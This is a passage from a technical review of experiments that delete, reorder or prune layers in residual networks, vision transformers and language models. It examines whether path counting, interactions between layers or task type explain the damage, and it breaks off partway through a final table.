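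The gap between effective and average path length may also be smaller in shallower networks. In Veit and colleagues' network, the peak near 11 blocks is about 60% below the average of 27. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (Fischer and Pitts, 2026) weighted paths by gradient in three residual networks of 18 to 50 layers and in GoogLeNet, which has parallel branches instead of residual connections. The weighted average length was only 12–17% below the unweighted average. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models, and they were unusually inaccurate. The best reached 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 94% for Veit and colleagues' network.

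### Does the number of surviving paths explain the damage?

After ten deletions, only one path in 1,024 survives, yet the network still classifies about 80% of images correctly. After twenty, about one in a million survives and performance is very poor. Accuracy falls as the number of paths falls, but the number of paths doesn't predict by how much. Twenty deletions still leave 2³⁴ paths, about 17 billion. An ordinary ensemble gains little from having more than ten members, so 17 billion should be plenty if the paths were members of an ensemble.

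Weighting the paths by their gradient gives a more plausible curve. In the model above, the weighted total over all path lengths for n blocks is (1 + r)ⁿ, so with r at one quarter each deletion divides it by 1.25. One deletion leaves 80% of the total, ten leave 11% and twenty leave 1%. It still seems odd that losing a fifth of the effective paths in one deletion has almost no effect on the error. Explaining this requires assuming that the lost paths were largely redundant, which the experiment was meant to show.

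Deleting ten blocks removes only 19% of the total, and deleting twenty removes 37%. A single network that makes many small corrections could therefore produce the same curve, if its later blocks work less and less well as their input drifts away from the inputs they were trained on.

Abdi and Nahavandi approached the question by building networks with many short paths on purpose. Their multi-residual network puts k functions side by side in each block, so that a block outputs x + f¹(x) + … + fᵏ(x). They compared several networks with 1.7 million weights each on CIFAR-10:

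| Network | Weight layers | Functions per block | Paths | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, original design | 110 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 6.61% |
| Residual, newer design | 110 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 6.37% |
| Multi-residual | 14 | 10 | 1.8 million | 6.42% |
| Multi-residual | 8 | 23 | 13,824 | 7.37% |

The path counts here treat a path as a single route from input to output. Functions in the same block don't feed into one another, so a route either goes through one of the block's k functions or skips the block, which gives k + 1 choices per block. Abdi and Nahavandi instead count every combination of functions, which gives 2⁶⁰ paths for the 14-layer network and 2⁶⁹ for the 8-layer one. Neither count predicts the errors. Under the single-route count, the 14-layer network does as well as the 110-layer ones with ten billion times fewer paths, and under Abdi and Nahavandi's count, the network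 with the most paths has the highest error.

In further runs, an 8-layer network with four functions per block had 9.28% error, against 7.75% for a 24-layer residual network with the same number of weights. A 20-layer multi-residual network matched a 68-layer residual network, and a 30-layer one did slightly better than a 110-layer one (5.89% against 6.02%). Abdi and Nahavandi conclude that above roughly 20 layers, adding functions helps more than adding depth. They present the results as support for the ensemble view, but training a shallow network separately provides little evidence about how the blocks of a deep one depend on each other. The results mainly show that a network does not need 110 layers to do well on CIFAR-10.

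### Deleting blocks from vision transformers

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti, Veit and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, repeated the deletion experiments on vision transformers. They could remove any single block except the first without much loss of accuracy. They then removed several random blocks at a time, always keeping the first, and averaged over 25 random choices. Accuracy fell gradually as they removed more blocks, and faster in smaller models.

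The amount of training data also mattered. Among models of the same design that were first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, those with more training data tolerated fewer deletions, possibly because they made fuller use of their layers. The number of paths cannot explain this difference, because all models of the same design have the same paths.

Later work found larger differences. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed the blocks whose output was most similar to their input, which should be the safest ones to lose. ViT-Base, with 12 blocks, lost 7 points of ImageNet accuracy from a single deletion. DINOv2-Giant, with 40 blocks, kept 98.4% of its accuracy after ten. The table sets these results beside Veit and colleagues' residual network, counting each block as one function:

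| Network | Blocks | Deleted | Paths left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer residual network | 54 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 94% | about 80% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 80.3% | 3.3% |

ViT-Base did by far the worst, even though it kept by far the largest share of its paths. Part of the reason must be that it is shallow, so its output depends more on each block. In a similar experiment in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024), ViT-B's accuracy was near zero after it lost a third of its blocks. ViT-L and a convolutional network called RepLKNet, which have twice as many blocks, still had about 75% accuracy after losing the same proportion. The experiment did not include ordinary residual networks because they were much more fragile than ViT-B. Residual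 connections alone are evidently not enough to make a network robust to deletion.

A deep network can still be sensitive to layer deletion. DINOv3 ViT-Large has 24 blocks, but it got worse in every configuration that Viespoli and Nanni tried, even after they trained a new final classifier for it. Its average accuracy across 12 smaller image datasets fell from 84.9% to 77.2% after four deletions and to 57.1% after eight. DINOv2-Giant, tested in the same way, still averaged 82.0% after eight. Viespoli and Nanni suspect that DINOv3 has little spare capacity because it is a compressed copy of a model with about 7 billion weights, but they tested only one such model.

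Training also affects how well a network tolerates deletion. DeiT-Base has the same 12 blocks as ViT-Base but a different training recipe, and Viespoli and Nanni found that it tolerated about twice as many deletions. Freiberger and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 while dropping each layer with a probability of 20%, and the model kept 70–80% accuracy with three of its 12 layers missing. Stochastic depth may therefore help vision transformers more than it helped Veit and colleagues' residual network. Jacobs and colleagues found a possible reason in small vision transformers, where higher drop rates made the representations of different layers more alike.

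An experiment on parts of blocks is even harder to reconcile with path counting. The 40 blocks of DINOv2-Giant contain 80 functions, an attention part and an MLP in each block. Removing ten whole blocks breaks many more paths than removing ten attention parts or ten MLPs. But Viespoli and Nanni found that the model kept 98.4% of its accuracy without ten blocks, 83.7% without ten attention parts and 89.5% without ten MLPs. Perhaps the two parts of a block work as a pair, and the output of one does harm without the other. The three procedures also chose their deletions from different places in the network, which could explain some of the difference. By contrast, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing single parts from their models did less harm than removing whole blocks.

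Some of the accuracy lost when blocks are deleted may not come from lost information. With four blocks missing and its original classifier, ViT-Base scored 3.3% on ImageNet. When Viespoli and Nanni trained a new classifier on the same reduced network for each of the 12 smaller datasets, it averaged 77.3%, against 79.3% for the full network. These averages are not directly comparable with the ImageNet score, because the smaller datasets have far fewer categories. Still, the reduced network evidently kept most of the useful information, in a form that the original classifier could not use. Some blocks are also simple enough to replace. *TOAST* (2024) describes replacing selected transformer blocks with a linear map, or removing them, with almost no loss of accuracy on a set of 100 image categories.

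### Whether later blocks respond to a deletion

The deletion experiments measured accuracy after layers were removed. They did not compare the later blocks' outputs in the damaged and intact networks, so they cannot show how the network kept working.

Accuracy alone cannot show self-repair, in which later blocks make up for a deleted block's missing output. If the correct category scored far enough above the others before the deletion, the network still classifies the image correctly with or without self-repair.

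Two explanations predict that accuracy will hold up after a block is deleted, but they disagree about what the later blocks do. If the paths depend little on one another, the later blocks should behave much as before. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) proposes instead that each block approximates a step of gradient descent on the activations, moving them in a direction that lowers the loss. On that account, the block after a deleted one starts from a slightly worse position and might well take a larger step to make up for it.

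Two of the vision transformer studies come closer to observing this. Jacobs and colleagues slightly disturbed the activations at one layer and followed the effect through the rest of the network. On average, the direction of the activations moved back towards its undisturbed course, which looks like a form of correction. The exception was the class token, a vector that the classifier uses for its answer, where disturbances in the late layers had a growing effect on the final direction. However, deleting a whole layer may be a much larger disturbance than the ones they tested.

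Freiberger and colleagues moved layers to different positions and measured how much each one added to the class token. In ordinary ViT-B/16, this amount depended little on the layer's position. They then fine-tuned the model with its layers in a new random order for every batch, which raised its accuracy in random order from 0.13% to 62.77% but lowered its accuracy in the original order to 75.22%. After this training, layers generally added less the further they were from their original position, so the residual connection passed their input on almost unchanged. Layers can therefore learn to adjust their output when their input is unusual, but ordinary training had not produced this behavior in this model.

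## Deleting or swapping one layer in a language model

Deleting a layer from a language model usually does little harm. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues deleted each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers in turn and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile, the large text collection used to train the model. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other caused an increase in perplexity that they called "nearly imperceptible". They believed this was the first such experiment on a transformer, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues had done it with vision transformers in 2021.

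They also looked at what each layer does in the intact model. A layer's output moves the residual stream a small step, which changes the loss by roughly the inner product of the step and the loss gradient. At every layer, the step pointed towards lower loss at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarity with the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in size, so most of each step was at right angles to the direction that lowers loss fastest. The alignment was still far greater than chance, since only one random pair of vectors in twenty had a similarity below −0.0006. If each layer makes a small improvement, deleting one loses only that improvement. This fits the account in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, but it doesn't explain why the model can't do without the first layer, whose step also points towards lower loss.

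### Deletions across two model families

Lad and colleagues ran a larger study on four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (24 or 32 layers), using one million tokens from the Pile. Without retraining, they zero-ablated each layer and, in separate runs, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, so that layer 4 ran before layer 3, for instance. For each change they recorded the KL divergence from the intact model, agreement on the top token, the loss, and the entropy of the predictions (how widely the probability is spread over tokens). Results on three benchmarks followed the same pattern as the KL divergence.

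The damaged models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. This range must exclude the first layer, where the damage was catastrophic. Loss may rise only slightly even when 28% of top predictions change, because the top token can change wherever two candidates have nearly equal probability.

A small rise in loss can also look like nothing on a plot that has to fit the first layer. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, gives the cost of single deletions in perplexity, with layers numbered from 0:

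| Model | Layers | Rise in perplexity after deleting one layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Medium | 24 | layer 5: 5.1%; layer 15: 5.4%; layer 13: 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | layers 11 and 25: 9.2% each; layer 3: 20.2%; layer 2: 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | layer 17: 2.5%; layer 10: 6.6%; layer 7: 9.6%; layer 32: 11.2%; layer 1: 23.0%; layer 35: 72.3%; layer 6: 73.9% |

A 5% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.05 in loss. Deleting the layer that Garcia's score ranked as least replaceable in GPT-2-Medium, evidently the first, raised perplexity from 19 to 9,861, a rise of more than 6 in loss. The middle layers look dispensable by comparison. In Qwen3-8B, however, the most damaging deletions are not only at the ends. Deleting layer 6 does as much damage as deleting the last layer, and Garcia does not explain why.

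### The first and last layers

When Lad and colleagues deleted the first layer or swapped it with the second, every model's predictions became very high in entropy, spreading probability over many tokens instead of repeating one fixed token. They suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, because it turns raw token vectors into the form that all later layers work with. They describe it as a function of the current token alone. That is true of its input at each position, but its attention heads already bring in information from other positions.

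The number of paths can't explain why deleting some layers does more damage than deleting others, since deleting any layer breaks half of them. In GPT-2-Medium, deleting the first layer destroys the model, while deleting layer 5 reduces its performance by 5%. The first layer is different because every later layer learned to work on a stream that already contained its output. This is true to a lesser degree of the second and third layers, which may be why deleting early layers in Llama does more damage than deleting middle ones.

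In some of the Pythia models, swapping the last layer with the one before it was about as destructive as interfering with the first layer. The GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions after the same swap.

### Why a swap does less harm than a deletion

Lad and colleagues found that swapping two adjacent layers in the middle of the network changed the output less than deleting one of them, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found in vision transformers. Lad and colleagues took this as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning their order doesn't matter, and called for more experiments.

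The algebra shows what a harmless swap requires. Let layer f run before layer g, with x as the stream they start from:

intact: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

f deleted: x + g(x)

When layer f is followed by layer g, g's output depends partly on what f has added, and the reverse holds if they are swapped. Let Δg = g(x + f(x)) − g(x) be the change that f's output makes to g's, and Δf = f(x + g(x)) − f(x) the change that g's output makes to f's. The intact stream then differs from the swapped one by Δg − Δf, and from the one without f by f(x) + Δg. Swapping the layers therefore changes only the interaction terms, while deleting f also removes its own contribution, f(x). If both interactions are small, the order hardly matters, and the two layers together output roughly x + f(x) + g(x). This is the kind of independence that the ensemble view assumes, at least between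 neighbours.

Garcia argues that if two layers nearly commute, their interactions are small, so deleting the one with the smaller output is safe. Garcia doesn't offer this as a guarantee, and the first step doesn't always hold, because a swap is also harmless when the interactions are large and equal. Suppose f and g both add their input to itself, doubling it. Running them in either order turns x into 4x, so they commute, but each interaction is x, as large as f(x). Two layers that do the same thing can therefore be swapped harmlessly even when they depend strongly on each other.

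Swapping two layers can be harmless even if they do different things. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, and layer f doubles the first while layer g doubles the second. The layers don't interact, so their order makes no difference. But deleting f leaves the first number at half its correct value, and no other layer corrects it.

Lad and colleagues compared the output of each moved component in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B with its output in the intact model. The outputs generally kept a similar direction, so the components were not very sensitive to their new position. This is more direct evidence of small interactions than the swap scores, though the comparison covers only the outputs' direction, not their size.

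The pattern changed about halfway through both models. In the first half, an MLP moved one place earlier produced an output more like that of the layer it displaced than like its own original output. This suggests that neighbouring layers do overlapping work and adjust to their position. In the second half, moved MLPs kept producing their original outputs, which were nearly at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. These layers seem to be specialised, like the layers in the two-number example. The outputs of late attention heads became more sensitive to position in Pythia and more redundant in GPT-2.

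The tolerance to reordering is also limited to nearby layers. Garcia trained a 152-million-parameter model from scratch and compared swapping two layers with overwriting one of them with a copy of the other. Swapping adjacent layers changed the output about a third as much as copying did, but swapping layers three places apart changed it slightly more than copying did.

### Replacing one layer with another

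Garcia's main point is that researchers call layers "redundant" or "equivalent" on the strength of tests that measure different things. *No Free Swap* covers four of them:

- Replacement copies layer j's weights into layer i's place, so that j runs twice and i not at all. The score is the KL divergence from the intact model in the worse of the two directions.
- Interchange swaps the two layers' positions, as Lad and colleagues did.
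- Deletion removes a layer and measures perplexity.
- Averaging puts the mean of the two layers' weights in both places.

In GPT-2-Medium, Garcia scored all 276 pairs of layers by replacing one layer with the other on 100 prompts of 128 tokens. The best pair was 4↔5, with a mean KL of 0.036 in the worse direction. Nine of the ten best pairs lay within layers 4 to 8, and 98 pairs scored below 0.10. Garcia reports that every pair involving the first or last layer scored above 2.0, but also that 0↔1 was the only neighbouring pair above 0.10. These statements conflict, because 22↔23 is a neighbouring pair that includes the last layer. Garcia also gives about 0.001 as the average of the two directions for 4↔5, but the worse of two directions can't be 36 times their average. The two calculations rank the pairs almost identically, so the middle layers probably are similar to one another, but I would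 not rely on the absolute values.

The ranking also depends on the text. On 500 prompts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the best neighbouring pair was 1↔2.

Layers 4 and 5 were the most similar pair, but layer 4 was not a good substitute for layer 5. Overwriting layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 raised perplexity by 6.6%, while deleting layer 5 raised it by only 5.1%. The low replacement score therefore seems to show mainly that GPT-2-Medium depends little on what layer 5 adds. Averaging the weights of the two layers was far worse still, with a KL of 1.85, so layers with similar effects evidently need not have similar weights.

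In two larger models, the choice of test changed the verdict in one and barely mattered in the other:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair by replacement | 15↔17, KL 0.171 | 11↔12, KL 0.005 |
| Best pair by interchange | 25↔26, KL 0.056 | 25↔26, KL 0.001 |
| Pairs below 0.10 by replacement | 0 of 102 | 27 of 31 |
| Pairs below 0.10 by interchange | 18 of 102 | 31 of 31 |
| Cost of deleting the layer that replacement selects | 11.2% | 9.2% |
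| Cost of deleting the layer that interchange selects | 2.5% | 9.2% |

Under the replacement test, Qwen3-8B has no redundant layers, and deleting the layer that looks safest harms the model more than deleting a randomly chosen one did (6.6%). The interchange test identifies 18 similar pairs in the same model and selects a layer whose deletion does much less harm. The gap between the two tests grows with training. In Pythia 1.4B, it was about twelve times larger at the end of training than at initialization.

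The columns are harder to compare, because Garcia used more prompts for Qwen and included pairs up to three layers apart. Still, Llama's layers look much more alike than Qwen's by both tests, yet its least harmful deletion does nearly four times as much damage. So a low swap score for a model does not mean that deleting one of its layers does little damage.

Within a model, the scores do have some predictive value. Garcia compared each pair's score with the damage from deleting the less harmful of its two layers. The rank correlation for replacement was 0.64 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.78 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.48 and 0.62 for interchange. Replacement ranked the pairs better overall, even though it chose the worse single layer in Qwen3-8B. In GPT-2-Medium, the correlation for replacement was −0.23. Garcia interprets this to mean that deleting a layer from a similar pair is less harmful, but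 a negative correlation means it is more harmful.

### Why GPT-2 is sturdier than Pythia

Lad and colleagues have two guesses about why GPT-2 holds up better and changes more smoothly with depth. One is that OpenAI trained it with dropout, which sets random activations to zero and so might teach a network not to rely on any one of them. The other is that GPT-2 spreads its weights over more layers, so each layer can make a smaller change. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, while Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers and about the same number of weights.

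Their design can't separate these explanations because the two model families differ in both respects. The families also differ in training data, in how they encode token positions, and in whether each layer runs its attention heads and MLP in sequence or in parallel. The test text also came from the Pile, which was used to train Pythia but not GPT-2.

In Garcia's replacement scores, where lower means more similar, deeper models within a family generally have more similar layers. The best pair in GPT-2 falls from 0.099 with 12 layers to 0.036 with 24 and 0.017 with 36, then levels off at 0.020 with 48. In Pythia it falls from 0.778 with 12 layers to 0.055 with 32. This is consistent with each layer of a deeper network making a smaller change. But the number of layers cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2-Medium and Pythia 410M both have 24 layers and are close in size, yet their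 best pairs score 0.036 and 0.137.

Position encoding also seems an unlikely explanation. Garcia trained models that differed only in position encoding, and the one with GPT-2's style had slightly less similar layers. The remaining candidates are dropout, the training data and the order of attention and MLP, but none of the experiments described here varied these one at a time.

### Four proposed stages

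Lad and colleagues propose that the uneven damage reflects four stages of inference. In detokenization, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. In feature engineering, layers up to about the middle of the model build information about meaning. In prediction ensembling, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens turn this information into candidate next tokens. In residual sharpening, the last layers suppress unlikely candidates and set the model's final confidence.

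Most of the evidence is correlational. Attention in early layers goes mainly to nearby tokens. A simple classifier that identifies a word's sense in context from the residual stream is most accurate at middle depth. Neurons that promote tokens become common after the midpoint, just as the prediction decoded from the stream starts to approach the final one, and neurons that suppress tokens become common near the end. These measurements, which also cover Microsoft's Phi models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, show what changes with depth, but not that the changes have to happen in that order or in those layers.

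In one intervention experiment, running a block of five layers twice lowered the entropy of the final prediction when the block came from the later half of the network, and repeating blocks at 80–90% of depth improved benchmark scores. This supports sharpening more directly than the neuron counts do. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls the stages a "hypothesis", while an earlier version called them a "framework". They also attribute the robustness and self-repair to the residual stream, but deletion scores alone can't establish this.

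Protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, show a related pattern. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models from seven families. They skipped a layer at some positions in the sequence and measured how much the later layers changed at other positions. In most families, skipping an early or middle layer had a large effect and skipping a late one had little. This difference was generally clearer in larger models. In the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM2, a widely used protein model, they could skip many layers in the second half with little effect on later layers.

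ESM3, which also learns from protein structure, was the exception, with its weakest effects in the earliest layers. Most of the families learned by filling in masked amino acids or by a similar method, so the pattern isn't limited to models that predict the next token. The test measures something narrower than deletion, because a late layer could have no effect on other positions and still matter a great deal for the prediction at the same position.

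### Average scores and narrow tasks

An average over a million tokens can hide a large loss on a few of them. If a layer matters for only 1% of tokens, and deleting it raises the loss on those by 2.5, the average loss rises by 0.025 and perplexity by about 2.5%. This is what deleting layer 17 costs Qwen3-8B. Garcia tested the same damaged model on four benchmarks, with 500 questions each:

| Benchmark | Task | Intact | Layer 17 deleted |
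|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | choose which of two words fits a sentence | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| ARC-Easy | answer multiple-choice science questions | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| HellaSwag | choose the likeliest ending of a passage | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| LAMBADA | produce the exact last word of a passage | 66.2% | 49.6% |

The model lost a quarter of its accuracy on LAMBADA and little or nothing on the other tasks. In the multiple-choice tasks, the right answer only has to score above a few fixed alternatives, so the model can still choose it after a shift in probabilities that would change the top token. On LAMBADA, the right word has to score above every other word in the vocabulary.

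Multiple-choice benchmarks can also overstate how much ability a model keeps after losing a layer. GPT-2-Medium without its first layer scored 0% on LAMBADA and at or near chance on the other five benchmarks Garcia used. Its average accuracy was still 62.5% of the full model's, because guessing gives 25% or 50% on those five tests.

Single components can also matter only for certain inputs. Lad and colleagues found an attention head in the early layers of Pythia 2.8B that gathers the pieces of a long word such as "refurbishments" at its last token. The induction heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied help only where text repeats. A model might score almost the same on ordinary text without such a head.

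In five pairs of layers in GPT-2-Medium, Garcia found that replacing any one of the 16 heads with its counterpart from the other layer produced a KL below 0.005. This shows that no single head matters much on average, but a head that continues repeated text would barely affect the KL unless the prompts contained a lot of repetition.

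## Removing many layers from a language model

Researchers have also removed a quarter or half of a language model's layers. The pruned models often keep nearly all their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they do much worse when they have to write out a calculation.

### Skipping, shuffling and running layers in parallel

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed how M middle layers of Llama2-7B run, without retraining the model, and left the first few and last few of its 32 layers alone. They tested each version on five benchmarks, rescaled the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and the intact model gets 1, and took the median.

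| Change to the M middle layers | Paths left through them | Harm (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|
| Run side by side on the same input, average the results, do this three times | (M + 1)³ | 1 |
| Run in random order | 2ᴹ | 2 |
| Run in reverse order | 2ᴹ | 3 |
| Run side by side once and average the results | M + 1 | 4 |
| Skip all of them | 1 | 5 |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | 2ᴹ | 6 |

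Scores fell gradually as M grew, except with copies of the centre layer, where they quickly dropped to chance. Copying that layer did the most harm even though it leaves every path in place, so the number of paths doesn't predict how much a change lowers the scores. Sun and colleagues found that the residual stream looks similar throughout the middle of the model, so each middle layer can use the output of any other. But the layers do different things with that input, and adding the same layer's output repeatedly pushed the stream away from anything the last layers had received in training.

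Running the layers side by side removes every path that goes through more than one of them. It also shrinks their contribution, because averaging M results of the form x + fᵢ(x) gives x + (1/M) Σ fᵢ(x). This is the first-order part of Dherin and Munn's expansion with λ = 1/M, applied to layers trained at λ = 1. The parallel layers need about M passes to add as much to the stream as the intact layers do, which may partly explain why repeating the step helps. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to M. Sun and colleagues offer a different reason, that some layers contribute only after others have added what they need.

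The damage also depended on the task. Scores fell fastest on GSM8K, which has grade-school maths problems that the model solves in writing, and on ARC, which has science exam questions. Scores on WinoGrande and HellaSwag held up better. When the layers ran side by side, every score except GSM8K's fell gradually. In one GSM8K answer, the altered model set up the right calculation for the cost of three sets of clothes but gave 42 × 3 as 142. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on the order of operations within a single pass through the model. A simpler explanation that fits this example equally well is that the altered model's output scores were slightly off, which matters in arithmetic because only one answer is right.

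Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B lost performance at about the same rate when Sun and colleagues skipped the same share of their layers. Mistral-7B behaved like Llama2-7B. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering of its layers, which agrees with Lad and colleagues' finding that Pythia models are less robust to changes than GPT-2.

### Pruning and healing

The best-known early pruning result comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They started from the exact sum in which the final stream is the input plus every layer's output. If the terms were many and independent, dropping a few would hardly matter. But each layer reads what the earlier ones have added, so they expected deletion to be safe only where the stream changes slowly. To find such places, they measured the angle between the stream entering layer ℓ and the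 stream n layers later, at the last token of a text:

d = (1/π) arccos( x_ℓ · x_ℓ₊ₙ / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_ℓ₊ₙ‖) )

They removed the block of n layers with the smallest average d. Then they "healed" the model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then dropped sharply to chance. The drop came with 45–55% of the layers removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing improved these results only modestly.

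In most models the angles were smallest among the deeper layers, so Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last. The pruned models did badly without healing, but with it they performed almost as well as models whose layers were chosen by angle. They concluded that healing, which is fine-tuning after the cut, repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not teach the model anything new.

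In healed models, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. For Llama-2-70B, this steady rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A heavily pruned model can therefore still predict ordinary text fairly well when it can no longer answer MMLU questions.

On GSM8K and HellaSwag, any pruning made Llama-2-70B worse. Gromov and colleagues considered whether the deeper layers matter for reasoning or whenever the model has to generate many tokens before its answer. To separate these explanations, they had pruned models write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, which they took as initial evidence that pruning hurts reasoning rather than long generation. This evidence is weak because the intact model scored only about 43% this way, against 69% when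 it answered directly, so writing out its reasoning wasn't helping. HellaSwag is also an awkward example of a reasoning task, since it asks for the most likely ending of an everyday scene, and Sun and colleagues found it to be one of the more robust benchmarks.

### What fine-tuning does not restore

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether better fine-tuning could restore the performance lost to pruning. They removed 25% of the layers and trained the pruned model on answers that the intact model had written, which worked much better than training on ready-made answers. Llama-3.1-8B then kept about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 63% on benchmarks where it had to write text, including maths and code.

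They also gave the pruned models a more favourable test. They fine-tuned all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems, with solutions from the intact model, and then measured accuracy on GSM8K:

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Pruned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Much more training might recover more of the lost performance. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half the layers, received about 94 billion tokens of further training with the original model as teacher. After some fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. They don't claim that recovery is impossible, and Minitron's developers reported stronger results after additional training on maths and code.

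Part of the damage is to arithmetic itself. Shrestha and colleagues gave the models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy fell to 29% after pruning. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B reached about 50% after fine-tuning, compared with 60% for the intact model. Errors can't build up over a single token, so at least some of the loss on GSM8K must have another cause.

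Removing layers does more harm when the model has to write longer answers. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) pruned Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model that can write long chains of reasoning. Its MMLU accuracy declined gradually as layers were removed. On AIME 2024, 30 competition maths problems that take thousands of tokens to solve, accuracy collapsed after one layer was removed and was near zero with 10% of the layers gone. In separate runs that limited the length of reasoning, the model mostly withstood the removal of one layer but collapsed with two or three removed. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked problems helped, but the pruned model fell further behind the intact one as both were allowed more reasoning tokens.

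The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least ten times. When they removed the layers that changed the residual stream least, the share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed and to 100% with two. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops but didn't restore accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing certain single layers ruined a model's maths while its text stayed fluent, so looping can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

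A small drop in accuracy at each step can also become a large drop over many steps. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 99.5% of the time, it completes 61% of its solutions without an error. If the rate per step falls to 98%, it completes 13%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test with one short answer would hardly change.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found a related gap when they set half of Qwen3-8B's individual weights to zero without removing any layers. The pruned model often failed to write an answer that it could still pick from a list. In those cases the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5, so it was usually still near the top. As on LAMBADA, that isn't enough when the model has to produce the answer itself, and a wrong first token then affects the rest of the answer.

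Some layers matter far more for maths than the average layer. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B sharply reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Deleting layer 6 also raised perplexity the most in Garcia's tests of the same model. Shrestha and colleagues found such layers in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, at different depths in each.

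### Why several deletions cost more than the single ones suggest

Garcia's results for GPT-2-Medium show how the damage from several deletions combines. The perplexities below are for WikiText-2:

| Layers deleted | Perplexity | Rise | Rise if the single losses compounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.19 | | |
| 5 | 20.17 | 5.1% | |
| 15 | 20.23 | 5.4% | |
| 13 | 20.43 | 6.5% | |
| 5 and 15 | 21.45 | 11.8% | 10.8% |
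| 5, 13 and 15 | 23.46 | 22.3% | 18.0% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so if each deletion added a fixed amount to the loss, the perplexity ratios would multiply. For layers 5 and 15, the predicted ratio is 1.051 × 1.054 = 1.108, and including layer 13 makes it 1.180. Garcia instead adds the percentage increases and reports 16.5% for the three layers, but they sum to 17.0%. Deleting layers 5 and 15 together raises the loss by about 0.009 more than the sum of their separate increases, and deleting all three raises it by about 0.036 more.

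Garcia attributes the excess to interaction between layers. When layer 5 is missing, every later layer, including 13 and 15, receives a slightly different stream and produces a different output. With each further deletion, the remaining layers receive a stream that is less like the one they received in training.

The excess is fairly small, however. When a well-calibrated model's scores change slightly, the loss rises roughly with the square of the change. If deleting layer 5 and deleting layer 15 shifted the scores in the same way, deleting both would double the shift and raise the loss by about 0.2. The measured rise is 0.11, close to the 0.10 expected if the two shifts were unrelated. The two layers therefore seem to have mostly separate effects on the scores, at least on average text.

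An ordinary ensemble would show some excess too, because each member matters more when fewer remain. If the error of an average of 24 estimates is inversely proportional to their number, the increase in error from removing two is 4.5% larger than twice the increase from removing one, and the increase from removing three is 9.5% larger than three times the increase from removing one. In GPT-2-Medium, the corresponding figures for loss are about 8.5% and 22%. So perhaps half of the excess would be there even if the layers didn't respond to one another.

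With larger numbers of deletions, the cost grows faster. These are the smallest rises in perplexity that Garcia found among several methods for choosing the layers:

| Model | Layers | 1 removed | 3 removed | 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
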